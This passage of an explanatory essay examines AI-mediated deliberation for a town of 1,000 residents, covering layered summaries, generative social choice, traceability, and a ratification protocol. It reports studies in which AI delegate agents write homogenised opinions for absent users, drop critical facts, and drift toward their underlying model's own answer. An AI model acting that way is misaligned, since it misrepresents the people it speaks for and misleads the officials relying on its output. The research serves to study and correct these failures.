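The layered scheme would turn many texts into one at 111 points. The largest test of this operation on public opinions is DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* It contains 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated an AI summary for how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers could use it.

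The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model averaged 0.622 and the worst 0.550. These scores are rough, since the scoring model's correlation with people's ratings was about 0.48. But the best general-purpose language model they tried as a judge reached only about 0.20.

The report on single summaries of 1,000 opinions, described earlier, comes from the same project and shows how large the gaps are. On a question about tariffs, people who thought their view was unusual scored up to 0.08 lower for representation than everyone else. On a question about how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. The researchers also used software to find opinions whose content really was unusual, and these scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When they picked opinions at random,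 the gap was at most 0.002. Gaps of a few hundredths are substantial here because the best and worst models differed by only about 0.07.

There was little overlap between the people who felt they were in the minority and the people who actually were. Someone who wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain might feel alone in that view even though it was common. Someone else linked tariffs to conversations about race and didn't know that this view was unusual. An organiser who asks residents whether they feel unheard will therefore miss many of the people whose views a summary is likely to drop.

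In DeliberationBank, average scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. These results give some reason not to put 1,000 opinions into one summary, but they don't suggest that models perform best with ten, the number of people at each table. The better argument for small tables is still that residents can check the result.

### When AI agents speak for the tables

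If residents are too busy to follow their table's statement through the higher layers, organisers may be tempted to let an AI agent rank and criticise drafts for them. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website that works similarly in *HABERMOLT*. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then writes opinions and ranks statements in discussions the user may never see.

The agents' opinions were more alike than they should have been. Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning opinions within the same discussion were, with higher scores indicating greater similarity. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745. When the agent first interviewed its user about the topic, the average fell to 0.649, but only 33 opinions came from these interviews, and the users interviewed may have had more distinctive views. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with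 the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Agents that people ran on other systems, probably with a wider range of models, were just as similar to each other, at 0.747.

If the AI delegates for ten tables all wrote alike, they would make the tables look more united than their members are. The delegates might then lose further differences by talking to each other. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 ethical dilemmas and 1,044 news topics into separate facts and marked those that could change a reader's judgment. They gave each AI agent some of the facts and a side to argue, let the agents discuss for three rounds, and checked which facts still appeared in their messages.

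In some discussions every agent received every message. In others the messages travelled along a branching tree, which is closer to a layered process. The share of critical facts that had disappeared by the third round was:

| Model | Dilemmas, all connected | Dilemmas, tree | News, all connected | News, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 65% | 68% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 | 23% | 23% | 35% | 38% |
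| Qwen 3.5 | 22% | 23% | 28% | 30% |

GPT-4.1 agents dropped 68% of the critical facts when they discussed the news topics with each other, but only 19% when they restated their views three times without discussion. An agent may still have stopped mentioning a fact because everyone had already heard it. Whatever the reason, in a layered process the next layer won't have a fact that is missing from the text passed up to it.

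The facts that remained were more general than the ones that disappeared. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether someone who knew only the surviving facts would get a misleading impression of the issue. When they included every fact that at least one agent still mentioned, the answer was yes for 65% of the dilemmas and 58% of the news topics. When they included only the facts that all the agents still mentioned, it was yes for 97% and 90%. These are one model's judgments, but they suggest a problem with looking for common ground in what everybody repeats, because the shared facts can be true but missing the facts that qualify them.

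The agents also moved towards agreement. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, topic and pattern of discussion, the final majority matched the answer their underlying model gave when asked directly. With only two possible answers, a fair amount of this matching would arise by chance, so this is moderate evidence that the agents drift towards the model's own answer. If they do, ten clusters that used the same model would all lean the same way, and their agreement would look like independent support.

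Wan and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but barely reduced the loss of facts. Mixing GPT, Gemini and Qwen agents worked better. This mixture lost 40% of the critical facts in the news topics, compared with 64% for a mixture of GPT versions. An agent can keep defending its side of an argument long after it has dropped the evidence, so organisers who want agents to preserve what residents know will have to record the facts separately.

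People who take part in such discussions may adopt the agents' wording. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had people and AI agents play a game in which random pairs describe things to each other until the group settles on shared descriptions. Groups with few agents settled on the people's descriptions, while groups with many reached an equally clear finding of strong consensus on the agents' descriptions, which were more abstract and less informative. This game differs greatly from a decision about a bridge, but a layered process with AI delegates has the highest proportion of agents at the top, where the town chooses its final wording.

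### How vague wording passes every layer

A statement could win approval throughout the town without settling anything, even if every step were accurate and every resident ranked the drafts in person.

Suppose four people at a table want a bridge, three want a ferry and three want no new crossing. The machine generates a draft for each position and a fourth that reads: "The town should meet the needs of people who cross the river while protecting its character." Everyone ranks their own position first and the vague draft second. The vague draft beats the bridge by six votes to four and each of the others by seven to three, so it wins under the Schulze method although it is nobody's first choice.

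If the other tables are divided in the same way, the next layer receives ten statements with much the same content. The mediator can merge them easily, and the tables' members will approve the result for the same reasons as before. All 1,000 residents might approve the final statement, but it doesn't show that 400 of them want a bridge, 300 want a ferry and 300 want neither, and it doesn't help the council choose.

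Ambiguous wording is worse than the vague draft, which at least means the same thing to everyone. People can approve the same ambiguous sentence while taking it to mean different things. Suppose the statement is that the town should build the bridge if it is affordable. At every table, seven residents take "affordable" to mean up to 10 million euros, and three take it to mean up to 20 million. All 1,000 residents approve the statement. When a builder asks for 15 million, 700 of them think the statement rules the bridge out, and 300 think it requires the town to build.

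None of the rules for combining judgments would detect this, because the fault is in the proposition. The sentence has unanimous support at every table, so it passes any threshold, however people are seated. Somebody at a table may write a critique asking how much is "affordable". But in the layers above, the mediator sees ten statements that all use the same word, which looks like strong agreement.

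The experiments suggest that this risk is real but depends on how the machine is set up. In the 2024 study, outside readers found the machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators, so small groups don't inevitably get bland text. Low and colleagues found a tension between statements that agents recognise as their own and statements that a policymaker could act on. They compared ten ways of producing a statement in each of ten discussions. Two AI judges decided how often each method's statement represented an agent better than a standard AI summary did, and rated how specific it was as a guide to action, from 1 to 5. Three of the methods show the pattern:

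| Method | Beats the standard summary (GPT judge) | Beats the standard summary (Claude judge) | Actionable (GPT judge) | Actionable (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements, Schulze method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model writes a summary with instructions to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Standard summary | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Low and colleagues' explanation is that a statement has to stay close to what everyone shares in order to represent them, while naming a deadline or a responsible body gives some of them a reason to object. But being specific lowers representativeness a great deal when GPT is the judge and very little when Claude is. A town could reasonably ask for specific drafts first and find out from its own residents how much approval the added detail loses.

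A statement can also score high on representation while hiding a dispute. Gudiño-Rosero points out that a party statement may satisfy every faction by including all their concerns in one voice, and so hide disagreements that voters would need to know about. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes the same failure in summaries of reviews, which can suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It proposes that software first combine the opinions with a distance-based rule, so that the language model only puts the result into words and doesn't decide how to handle conflicts.

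For the town, that would mean passing positions and numbers between the layers and writing prose at the end. The rule would still need clear propositions to work on. Organisers can check whether a statement is clear enough by asking residents whether it rules out the bridge, the ferry or having no new crossing. The statement hasn't settled anything if it rules out none of these, and if residents give different answers, they have approved different interpretations of it.

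## Keeping a collective output traceable to its members

Asking residents which options the final statement rules out will expose a vague sentence. It won't show how many people accept that sentence or how it got into the text. For that, the output has to be traceable, meaning that the town can show, for each part of it, which members support it and how the group arrived at it. There are three tests of this:

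- *Support count*: for each claim in the output, the town can say how many individual residents accept it, and in which sense of endorsement.
- *Visible derivation*: anyone can follow and check the steps that lead from what residents wrote or voted to the final wording.
- *Contestability*: a resident can challenge what the output says in their name, and a justified challenge changes it.

A method can pass one test and fail the others. A referendum produces an exact count of support, but voters can't contest the wording on the ballot. If a report links every sentence to the letters behind it, readers can see where each sentence came from, but they can't tell from a link to one letter whether three people agree with the sentence or 300.

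### Passing counts upward

The simplest way to get a support count in a layered process is to send numbers up the layers instead of verdicts. Every table votes on the same list of propositions and reports how many of its members accept each one. Each cluster adds up its tables' counts, and the town adds up the clusters' totals.

In the library vote, the three tables had 2, 2 and 0 supporters with the first seating, and 2, 1 and 1 with the second. Majority verdicts at the tables led to opposite decisions. Adding up the supporters gives four out of nine both times, so Sunday opening loses five to four wherever people sit, because a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are grouped. If *x*ᵢ is 1 when resident *i* accepts a proposition and 0 otherwise, the town's total is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀₀₀, and putting brackets around any ten terms doesn't change it. Nermuth's theorem about seating doesn't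 apply, because it concerns groups that pass on an answer from a fixed list.

Counting removes the distortion that layers cause, but the discursive dilemma remains. The committee of three would report totals of 2 for *Trade*, 2 for *River* and 1 for *Build* to the next layer, and majority voting on those totals is as inconsistent as before. The town still needs one of the rules that restore consistency, but it can now apply the rule once, at the top. The distance-based and ranked agenda rules need only the total for each proposition.

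Separate totals don't show how many people accept the whole output. The tables can measure this by counting complete judgment sets. For the bridge with three conditions, each table would report eight numbers, one for each consistent set. On a long agenda, there are so many possible sets that the tables would in effect be sending the individual ballots up to the next layer.

This method does well on visible derivation, since anyone can add up the 100 published reports and the members of a table can check their own. It reduces privacy, because a report of ten out of ten reveals how each person at that table voted. The method is weaker on contestability. A resident can dispute a wrong total, but by the time of the vote it is too late to object to a badly worded proposition.

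The tables also have to use the same wording. If one table votes on "the bridge is affordable" and another on "the bridge would cost less than 10 million euros", the town can't add their totals. So somebody has to collect residents' ideas and settle on a list before the vote. If each of 1,000 residents proposed one idea and everyone voted on all of them, the town would need a million votes. Grossi describes two ways to avoid this. A platform can show everyone the same ranked list, but then the ideas at the top get most of the attention. Or it can send different ideas to different people, which makes the count an estimate. If each resident votes on 50 randomly chosen ideas out of 1,000, each idea gets about 50 votes, and its measured support could easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low.

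The arguments people read before they vote also matter. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) points out that a poll's tally is usually public, but the selection of arguments shown to voters usually isn't. The paper proposes a rule for choosing those arguments and tests it in about 17,000 simulated runs. The rule covered the range of arguments no better than random selection did, and it did worse than random selection when attackers flooded the system with material. This is convenient for a town because random selection is also the easiest method to explain and check.

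### Passing several statements upward

A fixed list of propositions loses the reasons and shades of opinion that residents express in their own words. A table could keep more of them by forwarding several statements instead of one, but someone would then have to decide which views should be included.

The best-developed answer comes from Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*. Their method produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other, in which each statement speaks for an equal share of the people. It relies on a language model for two tasks. One is to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement. The other is to write a statement that suits as many members of a group as required. For a slate of five statements and 1,000 residents, the process works like this:

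1. Find a statement and a group of 200 residents such that the least satisfied person in the group rates the statement as highly as possible.
2. Add the statement to the slate and set those 200 people aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining residents until the slate has five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies "balanced justified representation". This means that if 200 or more residents would all give some possible statement at least a certain rating, say 5 out of 6, at least one of them must be matched with a statement they rate at least that highly.

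The proof considers the first of these 200 people whom the process set aside. All 200 were still available then, so the process could have chosen them and their statement, which none of them rated below 5. The statement it did choose had a lowest rating at least as high, so the person set aside must rate the chosen statement at 5 or more. If all 200 hold the same view, a statement that satisfies one of them satisfies them all, so their view is represented on the slate.

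The guarantee assumes that the language model performs both tasks perfectly. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o predict people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, and its predictions were off by 0.93 on average. They then used the model to turn 100 Americans' opinions on abortion into five statements, and matched the statements to equal-sized groups in a new sample of 100 people. In the new sample, 84 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

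Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also limited the slate's total length, so that a view held by nine tenths of the people gets nine tenths of the words. They tested their system on drug reviews and on suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. For between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they sampled, some group had a fair complaint about the slate. When they gave GPT-4o everyone's opinions and asked for a proportional slate, the figure was between 13% and 65%. The tests also used ratings from GPT-4o, prompted in a different way, in place of people's own, so residents might have judged the slates differently.

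A slate gives a rough support count, since each statement stands for a known share of residents, but the matches between residents and statements are predictions until the residents confirm them. Anyone who has the ratings can repeat the selection of statements, but Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the writing of the statements remains a black box. The model selects which parts of people's opinions to emphasise, which gives it some control over the agenda. They instead build a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and score each possible token by how well it fits a model of each participant. An auditor could recompute every choice, but a resident would learn little from the scores about why her worry about flooding disappeared.

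### Why a fair slate can lose a view in layers

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 residents want a ferry instead of a bridge, and that two of them sit at every table. Whether the guarantee protects them depends on where the town applies it:

| Where the slate is chosen | People | Statements | People needed for a guaranteed place | People who want a ferry | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town at once | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 200 | yes |
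| Table that forwards two statements | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | no |
| Table that forwards five statements | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | yes |

If each table forwards two statements, all 100 tables can leave out the ferry without breaking the rule. The clusters would then be unable to consider it, however fairly they treated the statements they received.

Forwarding five statements solves the problem only if supporters are spread evenly across the tables, which organisers can't arrange without knowing people's views in advance. With random seating, about 13% of the ferry's supporters would be the only one at their table. Others would sit in threes, where the third person adds nothing to the guarantee. On average, the rule would guarantee the ferry about 75 of the 500 statements that the tables forward, when a fifth would be 100. In an average cluster, the ferry would be guaranteed only seven or eight of the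 50 statements, short of the ten needed for a guaranteed place in the cluster's slate of five.

The underlying difficulty is that each table includes so few people. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model writes each statement from the opinions of at most (*n*/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*) people, where *n* is the number of people and *k* the number of statements, no method can guarantee a fair slate in every case. For this town the limit is 160, far more than the ten people at a table. They call the cases used in the proof contrived, because those cases contain a huge number of statements that each appeal to only one small set of people. If opinions have more structure, a random sample of people is enough for writing each statement, and the sample size doesn't grow with the population. But it does grow with roughly the fourth power of the number of statements, so the result is more useful for a country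 than for a town of 1,000.

In their sampling method, the model writes each statement from a sample, but the process then compares the statement with the views of everyone who is still available. A layered process could do the same: tables could write the statements, all 1,000 residents could rate them, and the town could choose the slate in a single stage. Choosing from existing statements is also easier than writing ideal ones. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applied a simpler version of the guarantee to comments about campus protests on Remesh, a platform where people rate each other's statements. Doing so improved representation without lowering the other measures of conversation quality.

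Sometimes the town needs a single text, so it can't give every large group a statement of its own. For this case, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a guarantee called the proportional veto core. A group with 20% of the people can block a draft if all its members prefer more than 80% of the possible drafts to it. The smaller the group, the worse a draft has to be for its members before they can block it. The Schulze method offers no such protection. In the paper's example, there are 99 neutral drafts that voters regard as interchangeable and one draft that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, the Schulze method selects it.

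One way to meet the guarantee is to have people take turns striking out drafts. With ten residents and eleven drafts, each resident in turn removes the remaining draft they like least, and the last one left wins. The derivation is easy to follow. Each person can be sure that their least favourite draft won't win, and if two people share the same bottom two, neither of those drafts will win. But individuals lose this protection if the upper layers give the vetoes to tables instead of people. The 200 ferry supporters are a minority at every table, so they might not control any veto.

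### Asking the residents at the end

Ratification means asking each member to accept or reject the final output. It is the most direct check on a layered process because it skips the layers. When two of three tables officially supported a bridge that none of the nine residents wanted, asking each resident whether they wanted it would have revealed the mistake.

If a vote by everyone is too much trouble, the town can ask a random sample. For a population of 1,000, the usual 95% margins of error are:

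| Residents asked | Margin of error when opinion is evenly divided |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 200 | 6 points |
| 400 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | none |

If 60% of a sample of 200 approve the text, approval in the whole town is probably between 54% and 66%. A much smaller sample can detect a large error. If half the town supported the bridge, there would be about one chance in a thousand that ten randomly chosen residents would all reject it. Small minorities need more than a sample, though, because 100 randomly chosen residents have a 12% chance of including nobody from a neighbourhood of 20 people who would lose their homes. The margins also assume that everyone in the sample answers, but people who distrust the process may be the least likely to reply.

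Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that people must be able to recognise themselves in a statement presented as representing them. A ratification vote tests this better than any measure of the text. They also argue that there is no single collective will for a procedure to discover, so such statements should guide a decision and not bind anyone. An approved text may be one of several that residents would have approved. Seven hundred people might accept the final statement when 900 would have accepted a draft that one of the clusters rejected, and the vote wouldn't reveal this.

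Ratification shows how many people support the text as a whole, but not how it was derived from members' judgments. Residents can only vote yes or no, so if they reject the text, the organisers know that something is wrong but not what. Voting on each sentence helps to find the problem, but deleting the unpopular sentences can create a new one. For example, a statement that loses *River* but keeps *Build* contradicts the town's own rule about when to build. Voting also can't reveal an ambiguous sentence that everyone approves for different reasons, so the organisers should use the ballot to ask residents what they think the text commits the town to.

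### Linking sentences to the people behind them

Provenance is a record of where each part of a text came from. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a detailed but untested way to keep one. Software splits a statement into short clauses and scores how similar each clause is to each resident's contribution. It then removes a contribution, has the model rewrite the clause, and checks whether the wording changes. Zaghouani calls this second step knockout regeneration, and it is meant to separate contributions that influenced the text from those that merely resemble it. Residents could look up what their contribution affected, or ask why a clause is there.

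Links of this kind make it easier to see how a sentence was derived, but they can't be used to count its supporters. A letter warning about damage to the river may well have influenced the sentence "the bridge would leave the river unharmed", because the model was responding to that letter. The knockout test can also understate the influence of people who make a popular argument. If ten people write that the bridge would bring trade, removing any one of their letters will probably leave the clause unchanged, so each will appear to have had no influence unless the software removes all ten together. Detailed links also reduce privacy, and people may be less candid if others can trace a sentence back to them.

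Zaghouani's proposal makes the output easier to contest. Each participant can challenge up to three clauses per round, and people from underrepresented groups can challenge more. In an invented example, 200 people discuss transport, and 12 of them want vehicles that wheelchair users can board. The draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 objects, the system offers three new versions of the clause, and the objector picks one. This fixes the omission quickly, but it also changes a text meant to represent the other 199 people, so they need to see the new version before anyone presents it as theirs. The whole output is reconsidered only if 20% of active participants request it, and the 12 are too few to meet that threshold on their own.

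Researchers can also trace ideas after the discussion. In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used language models to study the transcripts of an assembly that met in person. They followed how suggestions developed into recommendations or dropped out. They also reconstructed how each delegate's views changed, which an assembly's final report normally doesn't show. With such a study, the town can find where the ferry dropped out of the discussion. But if it waits until the recommendations are final, the finding comes too late for the people who wanted a ferry.

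### Corrections that few people make

A resident can contest a misrepresentation only if she notices it. On Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, a user can edit everything her agent produces for her, including its notes about her, its opinions and its rankings. After each edit, the platform recalculates the winning statement. Since users are usually absent when their agents act, the platform also sends each user a weekly email. A language model compares the agent's recent actions with its notes about the user, and the email highlights the action most likely to misrepresent her.

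On paper, this is the strongest form of contestability in any of these systems, but Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions ever revised one. The agents may have represented the other 83 users well, but more probably most of those users never looked at the opinions. Organisers therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as approval.

When a user makes a correction, the agent updates its notes and uses them in future discussions, but its earlier contributions to similar discussions stay as they were. The correction alone also doesn't show whether the agent had made a mistake or the user had changed her mind, so Low and colleagues suggest asking her. In the town, the two cases call for different responses, because a mistake casts doubt on the table's statement as it stood, while a change of mind may result from good deliberation.

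Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people correct the Habermas Machine earlier, by showing them its predictions of how they would rank the drafts. This would be useful in the layers above the tables, where predictions might otherwise replace votes. Layers also make some corrections less work. If one resident's opinion needs correcting, the system has to redo only three of the 111 statements, those for her table, her cluster and the town. But each redone statement is a new text, including the town's, which is meant to represent all 1,000 residents.

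### Checking each step and missing the drift

Tessler and colleagues expect layered deliberation to be easier to verify because residents can inspect the statements at every level. This has some merit, since layering reduces how much a resident has to read. If each opinion is about 65 words long, as in the 2024 experiments, checking a single statement against all 1,000 opinions means reading 65,000 words. With layers, a resident can find out whether her view disappeared, and where, by checking only the three steps that connect her to the final text. That means reading ten opinions, ten table statements and ten cluster statements, about 3,000 words in all.

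But each step can look faithful while the final text drifts far from what people said. Consider these statements:

- A table: "Build the bridge only if a survey finds that the river would be unharmed."
- Its cluster: "Build the bridge, subject to a survey of the river."
- The town: "Build the bridge, with care for the river."

A reader who compared each statement with the one before it might accept both changes as fair summaries, even though together they turn a condition that could stop the bridge into a nonbinding wish.

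The mediator can truthfully write that most clusters want the bridge, based on true reports about most tables and most members, when only 216 of the 1,000 residents want it. A reader who concluded that most of the town wants the bridge would be wrong, but checking each of the 111 statements against its inputs would reveal no error.

Layers therefore make it easier to find where a view was lost, but checking each step doesn't verify the result. That requires comparing the final text with the original opinions. The town could ask the writers of 50 randomly drawn opinions whether the final text is compatible with what they wrote, or it could list every claim in the text with the number of individuals who support it. AI can help with the reading. Tessler and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and others in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Such a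 model would be most useful if it received the original opinions along with the final text, and not just the statements from the layer below.

### A protocol for the thousand residents

These methods fit together if the tables propose and draft while individuals do the counting:

1. *Tables propose.* Each resident writes an opinion and reads the other nine at the table. The table then puts forward up to five propositions that people can accept or reject. Any two members can insist on one, so two ferry supporters can't be outvoted.
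2. *The organisers build a shared list.* They merge duplicates and publish which originals went into each proposition, so that anyone can object to a bad merger. Suppose 300 propositions remain. Each resident rates 30 of them, chosen at random, which gives each proposition about 100 ratings. The organisers use these to select 30 for the ballot under a proportional rule, which gives a place to any view shared by about 34 residents, as far as the ratings can show.
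3. *Everyone votes on the same ballot.* The tables and clusters only add up the votes. The town publishes totals for clusters of 100, which protects privacy better than publishing them for tables of ten, and lets the members of each table check their own.
4. *The town applies a rule that it chose before the vote.* For a decision such as the bridge, this could be the ranked agenda rule. For a statement of common ground, it could be a supermajority threshold.
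5. *A model drafts the text.* Each claim carries its support count and a link to the proposition on the ballot. The text also reports the main disagreements.
6. *Residents test and ratify it.* A random 200 read the draft, say what they think it commits the town to, and mark anything that misrepresents them. The organisers revise it, and everyone votes on the final version.

Suppose the vote on the bridge gives 720 residents for *Trade*, 640 for *River*, 610 for *Afford* and 270 for *Build*. The ranked agenda rule first accepts "not *Build*", with 730 supporters, then *Trade*, then *River*. Accepting *Afford* as well would commit the town to building, so the rule rejects it. The town can then explain in the text that 730 residents oppose the bridge, and that it set aside the view of 610 residents that it could afford one, because that was the smallest of the conflicting majorities. People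 who dislike this reasoning can still see it and argue with it.

The protocol takes a good deal of residents' time. These are rough guesses:

| Task | People | Minutes each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, read and propose | 1,000 | 30 | 500 |
| Rate 30 propositions | 1,000 | 10 | 167 |
| Vote on the ballot | 1,000 | 15 | 250 |
| Test the draft | 200 | 15 | 50 |
| Read and ratify the final text | 1,000 | 10 | 167 |
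| **Total** | | | **about 1,130** |

Zaghouani gives 12 to 15 dollars an hour as the going rate for paid research participants, so this would cost about 14,000 to 17,000 dollars. Zaghouani's estimates of the computing cost for a system with full provenance come to only about 16 dollars for 1,000 people.

The weakest point is the shared list, because whoever merges 500 propositions into 300 can lose an idea by combining it with a similar one. Publishing the mergers helps only if people read them, and Habermolt's experience suggests that few will. The organisers should send each merged proposition back to the tables that wrote the originals and ask whether it still matches what they meant. A town that has to save time could shorten the ballot or have a sample of residents do the rating. It should keep the final vote, which takes each resident only ten minutes and is the only step that would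 reveal that nobody wants a bridge even if every earlier step had gone wrong.
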